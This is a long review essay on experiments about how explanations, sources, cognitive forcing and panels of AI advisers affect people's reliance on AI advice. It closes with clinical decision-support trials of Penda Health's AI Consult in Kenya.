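The explanation probably failed because it gave people so little to check. A rule about a defendant's age and previous offences shows why the model predicted reoffending, but it doesn't tell the participant whether this defendant reoffended. People may also have skimmed the explanation, since it did not noticeably slow them down. The median participant took 18 minutes over 60 cases, ten of them for practice, which is about 18 seconds per case.

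The earlier experiments that Alufaisan and colleagues review had conflicting results. Explanations improved on the prediction alone when Buçinca and colleagues asked people about the fat content of pictured meals, and when Lai and Tan asked them to spot fake hotel reviews. Green and Chen found no added benefit for predictions about reoffending and loans. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who used house prices, and Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, who used incomes, found some signs of worse performance. Alufaisan and colleagues suggest that explanations may need material that people understand intuitively. This fits the idea that a reason has to make checking easier. Someone who reads that a meal contains cheese can look for it in the picture, but nothing on the screen shows whether a defendant will reoffend. However, Alufaisan and colleagues made this suggestion after seeing the results, and none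 of these experiments deliberately varied how intuitive the material was.

These experiments also face Fok and Weld's objection that a person who follows wrong advice may have had no way of knowing it was wrong. Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024), in *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, addressed this by calculating how much a rational person would rely on the model, given the participants' prior beliefs and the available information. They compared an opaque model with interpretable ones, whose reasoning people could follow. Interpretable models could lead people to rely on them more than was rational, and the excess varied between models that most researchers would call equally interpretable. Skirzynski and colleagues conclude that transparency alone is currently counterproductive for appropriate reliance. This conclusion is too strong for transparency in general, but it is a good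 reason to test the particular display that operators will see.

### When an explanation reduces the use of good advice

The main concern in the studies above is that explanations persuade people too well. *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, a 2024 conference paper by Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, found the reverse. The researchers asked 609 online participants to manage a bread shop and decide each day how many loaves to order before knowing the demand. Unsold bread is wasted, and ordering too little loses sales. For 30 rounds, most participants first chose a quantity and then saw the software's recommendation, which they could adopt or ignore.

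Following the recommendations every time would have raised profits by about 10% on average, and only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the software. Low adoption in this experiment was therefore mostly underreliance.

One group learned nothing specific about the software. A second received a "design" explanation, which covered the reasoning behind the recommendations and what the software could do. A third received a "mechanistic" explanation, which used a decision tree to show step by step how the software calculated each quantity. A fourth received both explanations. A fifth received no explanation but saw the software's running profit next to their own. The table gives the share of rounds in which people adopted the recommendation.

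| What participants saw | Stable demand | Variable demand |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 40.1% | 50.1% |
| Design explanation | 41.7% | 50.8% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 29.9% | 46.1% |
| Both explanations | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| Running profit of the software | 41.2% | 54.8% |

People who saw both explanations adopted 35.7% of recommendations overall, a statistically significant drop from 45.2% among people who saw none (p = 0.015). That is about three fewer rounds out of 30. The evidence that the step-by-step explanation alone lowered adoption was weaker (p = 0.074). The paper reports the overall adoption rate for this group as 39.9%, but the two figures in the table average about 38%, which fits the reported p-value better. The design explanation made no clear difference to adoption.

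Altintas and colleagues suggest that people who saw the calculation thought they could do it better themselves, which they call "computational overconfidence". This would explain why the step-by-step explanation had its largest effect when demand was stable and the task looked easy, although the difference between stable and variable demand was not significant. Following the software was worth only about 3% in extra profit when demand was stable, against 27% when it was variable, so the step-by-step explanation lowered adoption most where ignoring the software cost least. Among people who saw both explanations, adoption fell more when demand was variable (about 12 percentage points) than when it was stable (about 7).

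Explaining how a system works is different from explaining why it recommends something, and the first kind of explanation can make sound advice look crude. A worker who learns that a refund prompt appears whenever the customer says "refund" may start ignoring all such prompts. The worker is probably right to do so if the software does nothing more than detect the word. If the company has found that the rule usually works, it would do better to give the worker that record along with the rule.

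In the bread shop, however, people who saw the running profit trusted the software more but did not adopt significantly more recommendations than people who saw the recommendation alone. Altintas and colleagues recruited the group that saw the profit four months after the others, which weakens the comparison. With variable demand, people adopted more recommendations than with stable demand (48% against 38%), yet at the end they rated their trust one point lower on a seven-point scale.

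### Explanations and sources in language-model answers

Older techniques produced rules, scores or highlighted words. A language model can write a paragraph in favour of its answer, which is easier to read than those and may be more persuasive. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes two stages of research on this. In the first, participants thought aloud while they used a model's answers, and the researchers looked for the features that influenced their reliance. The explanation, inconsistencies within it, and sources stood out.

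The researchers then measured how these features affected reliance on correct and incorrect answers. Explanations increased reliance on both, which is the risk with a reason that merely persuades. These explanations were the kind of text that call-centre assistants now produce. With clickable sources, people relied more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones, as showing a reason is meant to achieve. Noticing inconsistencies in an explanation could also reduce overreliance. For example, a refund panel might state that the bill contains one charge and then refer to "the second charge", which gives a worker who spots it a good reason to open the bill.

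That last result means that inconsistencies in a long explanation sometimes help readers spot errors, though it doesn't mean that designers should value inconsistency. A vendor who polishes the text until it always reads smoothly may remove this warning sign without making the answers more accurate.

People don't often open sources, though. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier question-answering experiment in which participants clicked on at least one source only 22–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that sources in such experiments may help mainly because people see a respectable name on the screen. If so, a false or irrelevant citation could reassure people as much as a good one.

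Warren and colleagues put the evidence inside the task in their own experiment, which is also a chapter of Sun's thesis, and left out the names of its sources. They showed 208 online participants eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict of true or false and a percentage for its certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click on boxes to open two evidence documents, and had five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

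One group saw a written explanation of the verdict that summarised the evidence for it. A second group saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty that pointed out where the evidence agreed or conflicted. The third group's explanation only restated the verdict and its certainty. Warren and colleagues call this the no-explanation condition, but it is close to the empty explanation that Eiband and colleagues recommended as a control.

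| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restated verdict and certainty | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

Participants were about twice as likely to use a correct verdict as a wrong one, and the type of explanation had no significant effect on this. Those who saw an explanation of the verdict used both correct verdicts (by 3 percentage points) and wrong ones (by 4 points) slightly more often, while those who saw an explanation of the uncertainty used both slightly less often. If using a correct verdict and declining a wrong one each count as a good decision, all three groups made good decisions in 68% to 70% of cases. Warren and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one.

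The explanations changed what people read. In the group with no real explanation, 83% of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two. Many people apparently used the explanation as a summary instead of reading a document. Their decisions were not measurably worse in this experiment, perhaps because most of them still opened at least one document. Some also reported catching errors when the explanation didn't match the evidence. But relying on the summary is risky, because someone who reads nothing else depends on the model to include the inconvenient parts.

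Participants also reported relying on the evidence in about 68% of decisions, more than on anything else. But people who had seen only the restated verdict still reported using the "AI explanation" in about a third of their decisions, although it contained nothing that wasn't already on the screen, so self-reports about explanations need some caution.

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence enabled people to judge the AI's output regardless of the explanation. This is plausible, but their experiment can't establish it, because every participant had that access. A fourth group without the documents would have shown how much they helped. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* gives some support to the conclusion, since it found that explanations increased overreliance when the sources were behind links. But the two studies also used different tasks, and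 the fact-checking participants had an unusually strong hint to be careful, because their alternative to using the verdict was "do more research".

Even so, it seems sensible to show the relevant evidence on the screen with the prompt. In the fact-checking experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, far more than usually follow links. Operators must take an extra step to use Cisco's Source button or the optional links in HL7's cards, and many will skip it during a call or a consultation. A panel that displays the disputed line of the bill removes that step. It should also name the line's source. Many participants complained that they couldn't judge evidence without knowing its source, and some took the presence of statistics as a sign of quality, though a bad source can easily include statistics too.

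### From online participants to trained operators

Nearly everyone in these experiments was a student or an online worker doing an unfamiliar task, as in most of the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed. They had no colleagues to ask and knew nothing about the case beyond what the experimenter showed them. The best practical argument for showing reasons is that a skilled operator may notice a fact the software lacked. An online participant who reads that a defendant has two previous offences can't know that one of the convictions was overturned last year. Experiments like these can't test that benefit, so they may underestimate how much reasons help clinicians or experienced call-centre staff.

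Skill doesn't always protect people, however. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players, some of whom had appeared on national game shows, in tournaments with AI teammates. In one phase of the game, the humans on a team first agreed on an answer. They then saw suggestions from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The accuracy of the 16 systems in the tournaments ranged from about 30% to 80%.

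The teams did better with AI than either the people or the AI systems did alone. They rejected correct suggestions (underreliance) in 3.9% of the cases where they could have gained from one, and gave up a correct answer for an incorrect suggestion in 1.7%. But when one of the AI systems agreed with a team's incorrect first answer, the rate of underreliance rose to 64.5%. The strongest teams were particularly prone to this. An expert's first opinion is usually good, but when it is wrong, a system that agrees with it makes the mistake much harder to correct.

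Players abandoned wrong answers at a 12% higher rate when explanations cited specific clues from the question. This fits the argument about checking, since a player can compare the clue with the answer. But Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random. Each AI system wrote its own, and a system that cites the right clue may be a better system, or the question may be easier. Gor and colleagues also found that the features that made explanations persuasive, such as quotations, were different from those that predicted whether the AI was correct.

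People who use the same software for months form habits that a half-hour experiment can't produce. Participants judged 50 cases in the prediction experiment, made 30 orders with advice in the bread shop and checked eight claims in the fact-checking study. A hospital doctor may see more prompts than that in a week. Practice could help, as it seems to have helped the quiz teams, whose error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the tournaments. It could also teach people to respond to the look of a prompt without reading it.

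In a second experiment, Langer and colleagues posted a pointless questionnaire to 40 physicians and 40 people from the telephone directory. When the covering letter followed the usual form for such letters, the physicians were more likely than anyone else to return the questionnaire. Langer and colleagues attributed this to the physicians' greater experience of official mail. The sample was small and the letters did not test reasons, but the result is a reason not to assume that experienced people read more carefully.

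Advice is also wrong more often in laboratory experiments than in real use. In the fact-checking experiment, half of the verdicts were wrong, which lets researchers measure overreliance with few participants but would make a commercial product unusable. The error rate can change which explanation looks best. In the experiment, the explanation of the uncertainty had the highest rate of good decisions, at 69.6%, against 68.3% for the explanation of the verdict. If only 10% of the verdicts had been wrong and people had behaved in the same way, the explanation of the verdict would have done better, at 74.5% against 71.1%, although accepting every verdict would have been right 90% of the time. The differences between explanations are too small to take seriously in themselves, and real operators would presumably learn to trust a more accurate system. But a designer who wants to know which reason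 to show has to test it at roughly the error rate that operators will face, with enough cases for the rare wrong prompts to appear.

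## Experiments on declining advice and on contradictory advice

In most of the experiments so far, people had one adviser and could ignore it without penalty. Other researchers have changed how people can depart from advice, or given them advisers who disagree with each other.

### Letting people change the advice

An operator who half agrees with a recommendation may want to change it instead of rejecting it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 2016) asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict how 20 school pupils had ranked in a maths test, using nine facts about each pupil. Participants could get help from a statistical model, and the researchers told them its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Accurate predictions earned a bonus of up to $5.

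Before starting, most participants had to choose between using the model for all 20 pupils and relying only on their own judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues report that 32% chose the model when they could not change its predictions, 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could replace any 10 of the 20 predictions. A fourth group was not given this choice, and saw the model's predictions and used them as they liked. All three groups that could make changes were more accurate on average than the group that could not.

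People who could adjust the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles moved them by 4.7 on average. In a second study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference to how many people chose the model. They concluded that people wanted some control over the result but cared little how much they had.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with a different task and added explanations. Its 280 online participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. The model they could choose to use was off by about 80 bicycles on average. Of those who could not change the model's predictions, 51% chose to use it, compared with 74% of those who could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles. The average error was 128 bicycles in the first group, 110 in the second,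 and 100 among people who saw every prediction and could change it freely.

Half of the participants also saw charts of how the model used the weather and the time of day. Of this group, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of the others. The group's average error was 109, compared with 116 for the others. Neither difference was significant, though Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed well over 1,000 participants to detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they saw. These participants saw the charts only once, before the predictions began, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of giving a reason with each prompt.

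All of these groups did worse on average than the model's 80. Adjustment seems to have helped mainly by persuading more people to use the model. However, 68 of the 280 participants beat it, and all but one of them had access to its predictions.

The result is encouraging for prompts that recommend an amount. A company could let its workers change a suggested 20% discount to anything between 15% and 25%, which might make them more willing to use the software and would limit the damage from bad changes. But the limit also restricts good changes. If the company charged a customer twice, she needs a refund rather than a discount, so the worker still needs a way to reject the recommendation altogether.

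### Making people think before they see the advice

Another approach is to make agreement slower. "Cognitive forcing" interrupts people at the moment of decision so that they think about the problem instead of accepting the first plausible answer. Doctors already use versions of it, such as checklists and a pause before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on advice from a simulated AI:

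- Participants made their own decision, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- Participants waited 30 seconds for the advice while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.
- Participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. For comparison, some participants saw the advice and its explanation at once, and others had no AI. The table gives the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

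| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right ingredient, all questions** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Right ingredient when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Followed the AI when it was wrong** | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow wrong advice and more than tripled the share who found the right answer despite it. They still did far worse on these questions than people who had never seen the advice. Overall accuracy barely changed, so forcing must also have lowered accuracy on questions where the AI was right. Calculated from the averages, accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to about 67%.

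By the earlier inequality, overriding advice that is right 75% of the time is better than always following it only if br/a is above 3. The ratio was about 0.3 when people saw the advice immediately and about 0.8 with cognitive forcing. So the forcing helped people tell good advice from bad, but they would still have done much better by accepting every suggestion. If following wrong advice were much more harmful than rejecting right advice, the forcing could be worthwhile even without a gain in accuracy.

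The evidence that people liked the forcing designs less is not as clear as the paper's abstract suggests. Participants rated these designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Average trust and liking were slightly lower, but not significantly, and the designs did not differ in how difficult people found the task. The evidence for a trade-off comes mostly from correlations, in which people who trusted and liked a design less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Those who enjoy it more gained more from the forcing designs, and they were the ones who liked and trusted those designs significantly less.

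In Gor and colleagues' tournaments, quiz teams also answered before seeing the AI's suggestions. No team saw the suggestions first, so the results can't show how much answering first helped.

The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly in their effects, so a designer can choose between them on practical grounds. A pilot cannot wait 30 seconds for advice, and a call-centre worker with 100 prompts a day would spend 50 minutes waiting. Asking a doctor to enter a diagnosis before the software displays its own seems more reasonable, since the doctor has to record one anyway. Showing advice only on request is the least intrusive, but it doesn't suit warnings, because a clinician who has forgotten that two drugs interact has no reason to ask about them.

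### Second opinions and panels

Disagreement between advisers might have the same effect as cognitive forcing without a delay, because people can see that at least one adviser must be wrong. Ideally, they would then reject wrong advice and still follow correct advice.

*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants saw an AI's prediction together with second opinions from other people. Participants followed less of the AI's wrong advice but also less of its correct advice, and the overall change in appropriate reliance was not significant. They appear to have taken the second opinions as a reason to trust the AI less in general.

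*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used panels of AIs. In the main experiment, 260 people in Japan judged 50 cases each. Depending on their group, they predicted whether someone had a high income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the other person again. They gave an answer, saw the advice of one, three or five AIs in turn, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right in exactly 70% of cases, and a language model wrote its explanations.

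Advice from three AIs improved people's accuracy over advice from one by about three or four percentage points in the income and dating tasks. Advice from five was not significantly better than advice from one in any task. The next table covers people who had three AI advisers and whose own first answer differed from the majority of the AIs. It compares cases in which all three AIs agreed with cases in which they split two to one.

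| Task | Switched to a right majority: unanimous | Switched to a right majority: split | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Income** | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| **Reoffending** | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| **Dating** | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Here too, a dissenting AI made people much less likely to follow the majority's advice, whether it was right or wrong. On average, people who had disagreed with the majority ended up right in 53–57% of cases when the panel was unanimous and 47–51% when it split.

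Tsuchiya and Baba let disagreement arise from the cases instead of assigning it at random. The AIs were more accurate when they agreed, so it was sensible to follow a unanimous panel more often. Suppose that three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three will be right in 34.3% of cases and all three wrong in 2.7%, so a unanimous verdict is right about 93% of the time. A two-to-one majority is right only 70% of the time, because the dissenter cancels out one of the other two, so people should trust it about as much as they would trust a single adviser.

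Participants seem to have trusted a narrow majority of five AIs less than a single AI. When the panel split three to two and the majority was correct, participants switched to its answer in 22–31% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 36–59% for people given correct advice by a single AI. Participants were also less confident after seeing a three-to-two split, significantly so in two of the three tasks, and the advice did not significantly improve their accuracy. Some of this caution may have been justified. The AIs had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their mistakes were probably related, and the cases they disagreed on may have been harder.

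In another experiment, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the three AIs names, photographs of faces and a conversational style. These changes had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

### When agreement means nothing

In the panel experiment, a unanimous panel was persuasive, and following it was often correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) separated persuasiveness from correctness by deliberately making agreement uninformative. They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

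The 240 participants lived in Germany or Austria and had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but were not professionals. Each looked at 16 real advertisements and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Three independent car experts had decided the correct answers. The advice came from GPT-5.1, a language model, which assessed each car three times: once from the photographs and price, once from the technical specifications and price, and once from everything together, which gave the overall advice.

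All participants saw the overall advice. Some also saw the two separate assessments, some saw written explanations, and some saw both. Mishra and colleagues chose the advertisements so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate assessments agreed. Agreement between the assessments of the photographs and the specifications was therefore no reason to trust the overall advice more. The final column of the table is calculated from the published percentages.

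| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | br/a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall advice only** | 61.8% | 67.8% | 43.8% | 1.36 |
| **With separate assessments** | 63.1% | 72.1% | 36.3% | 1.30 |
| **With an explanation** | 63.9% | 71.8% | 40.0% | 1.42 |
| **With both** | 66.9% | 77.4% | 35.4% | 1.57 |

When people were shown more information, their share of correct decisions, which Mishra and colleagues use as their measure of appropriate reliance, rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. People with the fullest display followed correct advice about 10 percentage points more often, but they also followed wrong advice about 8 points more often. Correct decisions rose mostly because people agreed with the AI more, and it was usually right.

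There were only two possible answers, so anyone who overrode wrong advice was correct, and r is 1. The threshold for br/a was again 3, but the highest ratio was 1.57. Participants would have scored 75% by accepting all the advice, eight percentage points more than the best group scored.

Whether the fuller display is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In 100 decisions, it led people to accept about seven more pieces of right advice and two more of wrong advice. If accepting wrong advice did more than about three and a half times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the group with the highest score would have caused more harm than the group that saw only the overall advice.

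The statistical evidence that each part of the display improved decisions is modest. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.9 percentage points, which was significant on the one-sided test Mishra and colleagues had registered (p = 0.025). Showing the separate assessments raised it by 2.2 points, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.074). There is stronger evidence that showing the separate assessments changed how people responded to the advice, and this change came entirely from cases in which the assessments agreed.

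| | Right advice followed: overall advice only | Right advice followed: assessments shown | Wrong advice overridden: overall advice only | Wrong advice overridden: assessments shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessments agreed** | 70.8% | 80.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| **Assessments disagreed** | 68.8% | 69.4% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Each column combines participants with and without explanations. When participants could see that the two assessments agreed, they caught only a quarter of the AI's mistakes. When they could see a disagreement, they behaved as if they had not seen it. Mishra and colleagues had instead predicted that the display would help most when the assessments disagreed.

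The same language model had produced both assessments, so it could have made the same mistake twice, but their agreement probably looked like confirmation from two independent sources. A call-centre assistant could easily create the same impression by marking a discount as supported by both the transcript and the customer's history when one model had read both.

It is harder to explain why people ignored disagreement, when it had made participants more cautious in the panel experiment. The overall advice may have seemed to settle the matter, whereas participants in the panel experiment had to work out the majority for themselves. Mishra and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known what a disagreement meant, since nothing on the screen told them. The researchers did not record whether participants looked at the separate assessments, so some may have missed them.

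Participants in this experiment were right to ignore the disagreement, because it didn't predict whether the overall advice was wrong. In real systems, disagreement between sources may well predict mistakes, and operators who learn how their cases turned out might come to use it, but participants here received no feedback. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agreement can reassure people without justification, but it doesn't show whether people would use disagreement that did predict mistakes.

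### Ways to display a disagreement

Mishra and colleagues make three proposals, none of which they tested. The first is to show the separate assessments only when they conflict. This would avoid the false reassurance of visible agreement, at least at first. But operators who know how the display works could learn that a prompt showing no conflict means the sources agreed, and be reassured by that instead.

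The second is to tell people how a disagreement affects reliability. The refund prompt, for example, could read "The transcript and the billing record disagree. In such cases this recommendation has been wrong 4 times out of 10." The company needs records of which past recommendations were wrong to write this. If the records show no difference in reliability between agreement and disagreement, as in the used-car experiment, the company has no reason to display either.

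The third is to explain the conflict itself. In the experiment, each explanation supported only its own assessment, so a participant might read that a car's bodywork looked good and then that its mileage was high, with nothing connecting the two points. A more useful explanation would be "The photos show no damage, but similar cars at this price have driven 60,000 km less." This gives the buyer a specific comparison to check. This approach resembles the finding in the previous section that inconsistencies within an explanation can reduce overreliance, but here the designer would point out the inconsistency deliberately.

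Tsuchiya and Baba similarly recommend drawing attention to minority views and laying out the reasons so that people can compare them. They also consider having the AIs debate first and showing only a summary, but warn that this could hide disagreements people need to see. Drawing attention to minority views calls for caution too, since in their results a dissenting AI also led people to reject correct advice.

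In all of these experiments, participants were free to choose between advisers, and no adviser had any authority. If a supervisor has told a worker to refund disputed charges but the on-screen prompt is to offer a discount, the worker also has to know which instruction takes priority, and showing better reasons for the prompt may not settle that.

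## Trials in clinics and companies

Field trials test prompts on trained people doing their own jobs, with real patients or real stock, which resolves the main doubt about the laboratory results. But employers who introduce a prompt usually also introduce training, a new screen and closer supervision. If the work improves, the trial shows that these changes together helped, but the stated reason may have contributed little. None of the trials described here compared the same prompt with and without its reason.

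### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. In January 2025, Penda began giving some of these clinicians a tool called AI Consult, which sends their notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and displays its comments. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. The model returns a colour, a rationale for the colour and an action for the clinician to consider. The colour determines how much the tool interrupts:

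- Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, which the clinician may open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical concern. A pop-up appears, and the clinician must view and acknowledge it before continuing.

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can leave the plan as it was, so red is a soft stop.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a case in which a clinician had diagnosed a patient with bacterial tonsillitis. The blood test in the same record showed a haemoglobin level of 9.9 g/dL and unusually small red blood cells. AI Consult cited both values as signs of anaemia that the diagnosis didn't address, and recommended reconsidering it. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the record. A reason like this ought to help, because the clinician could check both numbers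 on the screen in a few seconds.

An earlier version, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button. Penda's quality team audited 100 of its responses, rated 85 of them 4 or 5 out of 5 and found none unsafe. But clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits, and often ignored correct advice when they did. Showing advice on request was one of the designs that reduced overreliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. At Penda it left about 40% of visits unchecked, presumably including some in which the clinician had missed a problem. The new version therefore checks every visit automatically.

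Automatic checks have to come at the right moment. Penda first ran them when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Penda moved the check to when the clinician moves on from a field in the record, such as the diagnosis. It also added the green tick, because clinicians who saw nothing were waiting in case an alert was coming.

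The new trigger had a fault. If a red alert about an earlier field appeared while a clinician was writing the clinical notes, clicking to acknowledge it counted as leaving the notes. The software then checked the unfinished notes and could issue another red alert, which the clinician also had to acknowledge. Korom and colleagues describe a "painful cycle" of inappropriate pop-ups. Engineers found the fault in testing and stopped acknowledgements from triggering checks. A good rationale in each pop-up wouldn't have fixed this, because the alerts were about notes the clinician hadn't finished.

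### The 2025 study and the ignored alerts

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording the alerts it would have issued without displaying them. Korom and colleagues call this a quality improvement study, though the random assignment makes it close to a trial. They report a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. The difference seems to come from two swapped digits, since OpenAI's post gives the AI group 20,859 visits and the paper gives it 20,589.

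Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the record was still red at its last check. At the start, the rate was 35–40% both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for those who couldn't.

Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts, found them generally good and decided to encourage clinicians to act on them. From March, respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and managers discussed real cases in which acting on an alert had improved care. Managers also told each clinician their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked among their colleagues'. The rate in the AI group fell to 20%, while the shadow rate in the other group stayed at about 40%.

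To measure errors, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. The table gives the relative reduction in errors in the AI group, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| **Diagnostic errors** | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| **Treatment errors** | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

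Red alerts came with a rationale in both periods, so stating the reason was not enough to make clinicians act. That is probably the most useful finding here for designers, but the two periods differed in other ways. During the first month the software was slow and red alerts did not always appear, so some clinicians may have missed alerts rather than ignored them. Penda fixed the speed and adjusted the thresholds in the same weeks. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap.

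With the tool, diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from roughly 57% to 49%, as calculated from the relative reductions and the published numbers of visits needed to avoid one error. When two of the physicians who identified these errors rated the same visit, their agreement on what counted as an error was only "fair" (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

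Clinicians with AI Consult also spent longer on visits, a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0 without it. Korom and colleagues found that the extra time was concentrated in visits with many checks, which suggests clinicians spent it dealing with the feedback. Some of the benefit may have come from slowing down and looking again, as with the cognitive forcing designs.

The share of visits in which the tool's first check of any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed at 45–50% in the other group. This drop is hard to explain by compliance alone. Clinicians seem to have learned what the tool would flag and dealt with it in advance. A rationale could plausibly help with this learning more than a bare warning would, but the study had no group that saw bare warnings. Penda could test this fairly easily by showing some clinicians the colour and the suggested action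 without the rationale.

### What the left-in-red rate rewards

The left-in-red rate measures adherence, so a clinician who overrides a wrong alert scores the same as one who ignores a right one. Korom and colleagues checked the measure against the physicians' ratings. When the last treatment check was red, the physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits, compared with 54% for yellow and 34% for green. The colours also tracked errors in diagnosis and history-taking. For investigations such as laboratory tests, the error rate barely differed by colour, at 29% for red, 33% for yellow and 31% for green.

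The physicians found no treatment error in about a third of the visits that ended with a red treatment alert, so the clinician may have been right to leave the plan alone in many of them. One clinician complained of receiving red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Giving the injection would worsen that clinician's position in Penda's ranking.

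By the end of the study, clinicians at the 10th percentile of the left-in-red rate had reduced it to zero. They may have become very good at resolving real problems, or they may have been doing whatever turned the screen green. The physicians rated the quality of the records, so changes made to satisfy the software could improve those ratings too. Korom and colleagues raise a related possibility, noting that language models rating the same records found larger benefits for treatment than the physicians did.

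Patients did not report a clear benefit. At a follow-up call, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only about 39% of patients answered the call. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several authors worked at Penda.

### The 2026 randomised trial

The next trial started four days after the first study ended, and its main outcome was patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

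The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were lower in the AI group (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, so the result is consistent with no effect.

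The AI group had more treatment failures, but its odds of failure were lower after adjustment. The split of patients between the two groups varied widely by clinic. At one clinic, control officers saw 585 of the 675 patients in the trial, and at another they saw 24 of 353. If failure was more common at the clinics where the AI group saw most of its patients, the raw percentages would make AI Consult look worse than it was. The adjustment is reasonable, but the direction of the result depends on it, since the unadjusted odds ratio, calculated from the counts, is about 1.08. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease that wasn't statistically significant, which could give the impression that fewer patients in the AI group had a treatment failure.

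Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. They conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told the broadcaster that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Few employers could run a trial that large, and comparing two versions of the rationale would probably take even more people. Trials that test stated reasons will therefore usually have to measure decisions instead of patients' health.

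The trial did find better records in the AI group, according to a panel of six Kenyan family physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans. The groups did not clearly differ in the rate of correct antibiotic use or in the treatment of high blood pressure, though antibiotic spending fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the model cost to run. Median visits lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the longer visits in the earlier study may not be inevitable with the tool.

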